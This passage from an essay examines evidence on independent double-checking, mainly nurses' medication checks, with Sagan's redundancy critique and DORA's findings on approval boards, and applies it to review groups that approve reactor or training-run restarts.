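Hospitals have better data on checking than nuclear plants do, because nurses routinely check each other's work. Before giving certain medicines, a nurse must ask a colleague to confirm that the drug, dose and other details are right. If the first nurse says "this is 5 milligrams of morphine, can you check it?", researchers call the check primed, not independent.

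Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*, assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking in a simulation with planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked found the error in a dose based on the patient's weight, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks.

That is a large difference, but the trial was small. If double-checking made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Four of the pairs assigned to single checks double-checked anyway, which may have made the two groups more alike. Two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the error.

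Practice on real wards is further from the ideal. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital's written policy set out independent checking step by step, with a flow chart. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, nurses checked only 36 (1 per cent) independently. They did primed checks for more than 92 per cent, and incomplete checks or none for the rest.

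A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Doses that required a double check had 72 errors per 100 when they received one and 71 when they did not. These counts include minor errors, such as departures from the rules for preparing a medicine. The checks took about 133 hours of the checking nurses' time each day, which cost the hospital about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

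These figures are weak evidence about independent checks, because there were so few of them. They are still relevant to review groups because they show that nurses rarely checked independently, even though the rule required it and explained it clearly. Nurses complied with the visible part of the rule by finding a second person. A restart procedure that asks for two signatures could easily have the same result. It would be safer to build independence into the procedure, for example by having the second reviewer record a conclusion before the system reveals the first one.

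Where the policy left double checking optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and those doses had fewer errors (29 per 100, compared with 37 for the rest). Nurses may have paid more attention to checks they had asked for. They may also have made fewer errors because they were less busy, since the doses were not chosen at random and less busy nurses were more likely to double-check. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. It also reported that most studies did not establish whether the checks had been independent.

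In a trial published in March 2026, researchers made sure that double checks were independent. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, and each pair worked with single checking and with independent double checking, in random order, in a two-hour simulation. Across 640 chances to detect an error, nurses found 66 per cent of the errors when checking alone and 78 per cent with a double check.

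If the two nurses in each pair had missed errors independently, the pairs would have found about 89 per cent of them. The actual result is very close to the 77.5 per cent given by Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence. So nurses who worked separately, as the experiment required, still missed many of the same errors.

The match is probably partly luck, and it does not mean that the nurses influenced each other, since some errors are harder for everyone to see. If two-thirds of the errors were obvious to everyone and the rest were invisible to everyone, a second nurse would find nothing new even when working in another building. Restart reviewers therefore need different knowledge as well as separation, so that errors that are hard for one to notice are easier for another.

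The results behind the average differed greatly by experience. Nurses with at least five years' experience found 63 per cent of errors alone and 83 per cent with an independent double check. Less experienced nurses found 73 per cent alone and 67 per cent with the double check. That drop may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the second check helped them. The handbook's formulas can't describe a second checker who makes things worse, because they assume that even a completely dependent pair does as well as the first checker alone.

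### Less effort when somebody else is checking

The formulas leave out the possibility that the first checker is less careful because a second will follow. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* attributes the nurses' results to social loafing, an unconscious tendency to try less hard in a group, and reports that researchers have also found it in occupations from aviation to rescue work. The less experienced nurses in the 2026 trial found about 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers.

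Loafing is most dangerous when reviewers already tend to make the same mistakes, because less of it is needed to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If a reviewer working alone misses 10 per cent of problems, two reviewers whose errors are independent would each have to miss about 32 per cent before the pair did no better than that. This would be a big decline for anyone doing serious work. If their errors are highly dependent, a rise from 10 to 17 per cent is enough.

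In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that posting more guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure, because the extra guards might introduce new ways for everything to fail at once, leave the work to each other, or encourage managers to take more risks. The Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) objects that the theory behind redundancy comes from purely technical systems, and finds nothing in the literature to suggest applying it to people.

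The last claim goes too far, because experienced nurses found many more errors with an independent double check. Sagan's warning about managers is harder to dismiss. Thiokol's managers recommended launching Challenger partly because they expected the backup O-ring to seal if the main one didn't. A team that trusts its review group might likewise submit restarts that it would otherwise have held back. If three independent reviewers must all agree, the team would have to submit 100 times as many unsafe restarts to cancel the protection they add over a single reviewer. With high dependence among the reviewers, a little over three times as many would be enough.

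His point that an additional guard can open a gate to thieves applies less to reviewers, because an additional reviewer who can only veto can't start anything. If restarts require unanimous approval, a careless or dishonest extra reviewer does harm only by blocking safe restarts or making the others less careful. If a majority of three is enough, two such reviewers could approve an unsafe restart over the third's objection.

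Sagan's argument also rests on cases, many of them failures. Cases can show that redundancy sometimes backfires, but not how often, because people don't write histories of the days when a second reviewer caught a mistake and nothing went wrong. The nurses' results are a better guide to the size of the effect, but they come from routine work. A nurse may double-check dozens of medicines in a week, while the people who decided whether to restart North Anna after an earthquake had never made such a decision before and worked on it for months, so they probably loafed less. Reviewing a hundred flagged training environments is much more like the nurses' job.

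### Approval from outside the team

Some organisations seek independent review by sending decisions to people outside the team. Software companies change their systems often enough to provide evidence on whether this works. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has surveyed companies about changes that need approval from a senior manager or a separate board. Teams that needed such approval tended to deliver software more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often. It recommends review by colleagues, supported by automated tests.

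A likely explanation is that an outside board sees only what the team gives it. If the team misses a fault, it won't be in the documents, and the board will miss it too. Salem's assistant general manager was in this position in 1983.

However, DORA relies on self-reports, and companies with fragile systems may add approval boards because their changes keep failing, which could hide a real benefit of the boards. Most software changes are also easy to reverse. The main concern when restarting a reactor or a training run is a rare disaster, and a board that prevented one disaster in ten years would hardly affect the share of changes that fail. The surveys give good reason to doubt that outside approval is worth having for routine restarts, but they are only weak evidence against keeping it for dangerous ones.

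Hospitals are now considering the same distinction. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues (2025) point out that double checks can harm patients by delaying their medicines, much as a closed stock exchange harms investors. In Britain, Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) sets out a study of whether hospitals can feasibly stop unnecessary double checks. Stopping them would give nurses more time for the remaining checks.

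Changing what reviewers look for may also help. In another simulation, nurses did a long series of checks using different versions of a checklist. Adding a specific instruction to check the patient's identity raised the detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points, while adding a second nurse in the 2026 trial raised detection by 11 points. The experiments used different tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but an extra line on a form costs far less than an extra person. At Salem, an instruction to check the breakers' timing would probably have helped more than another signature. Such instructions work only for mistakes that somebody has already thought of. Catching other mistakes still requires a reviewer who knows something the rest of the group doesn't.
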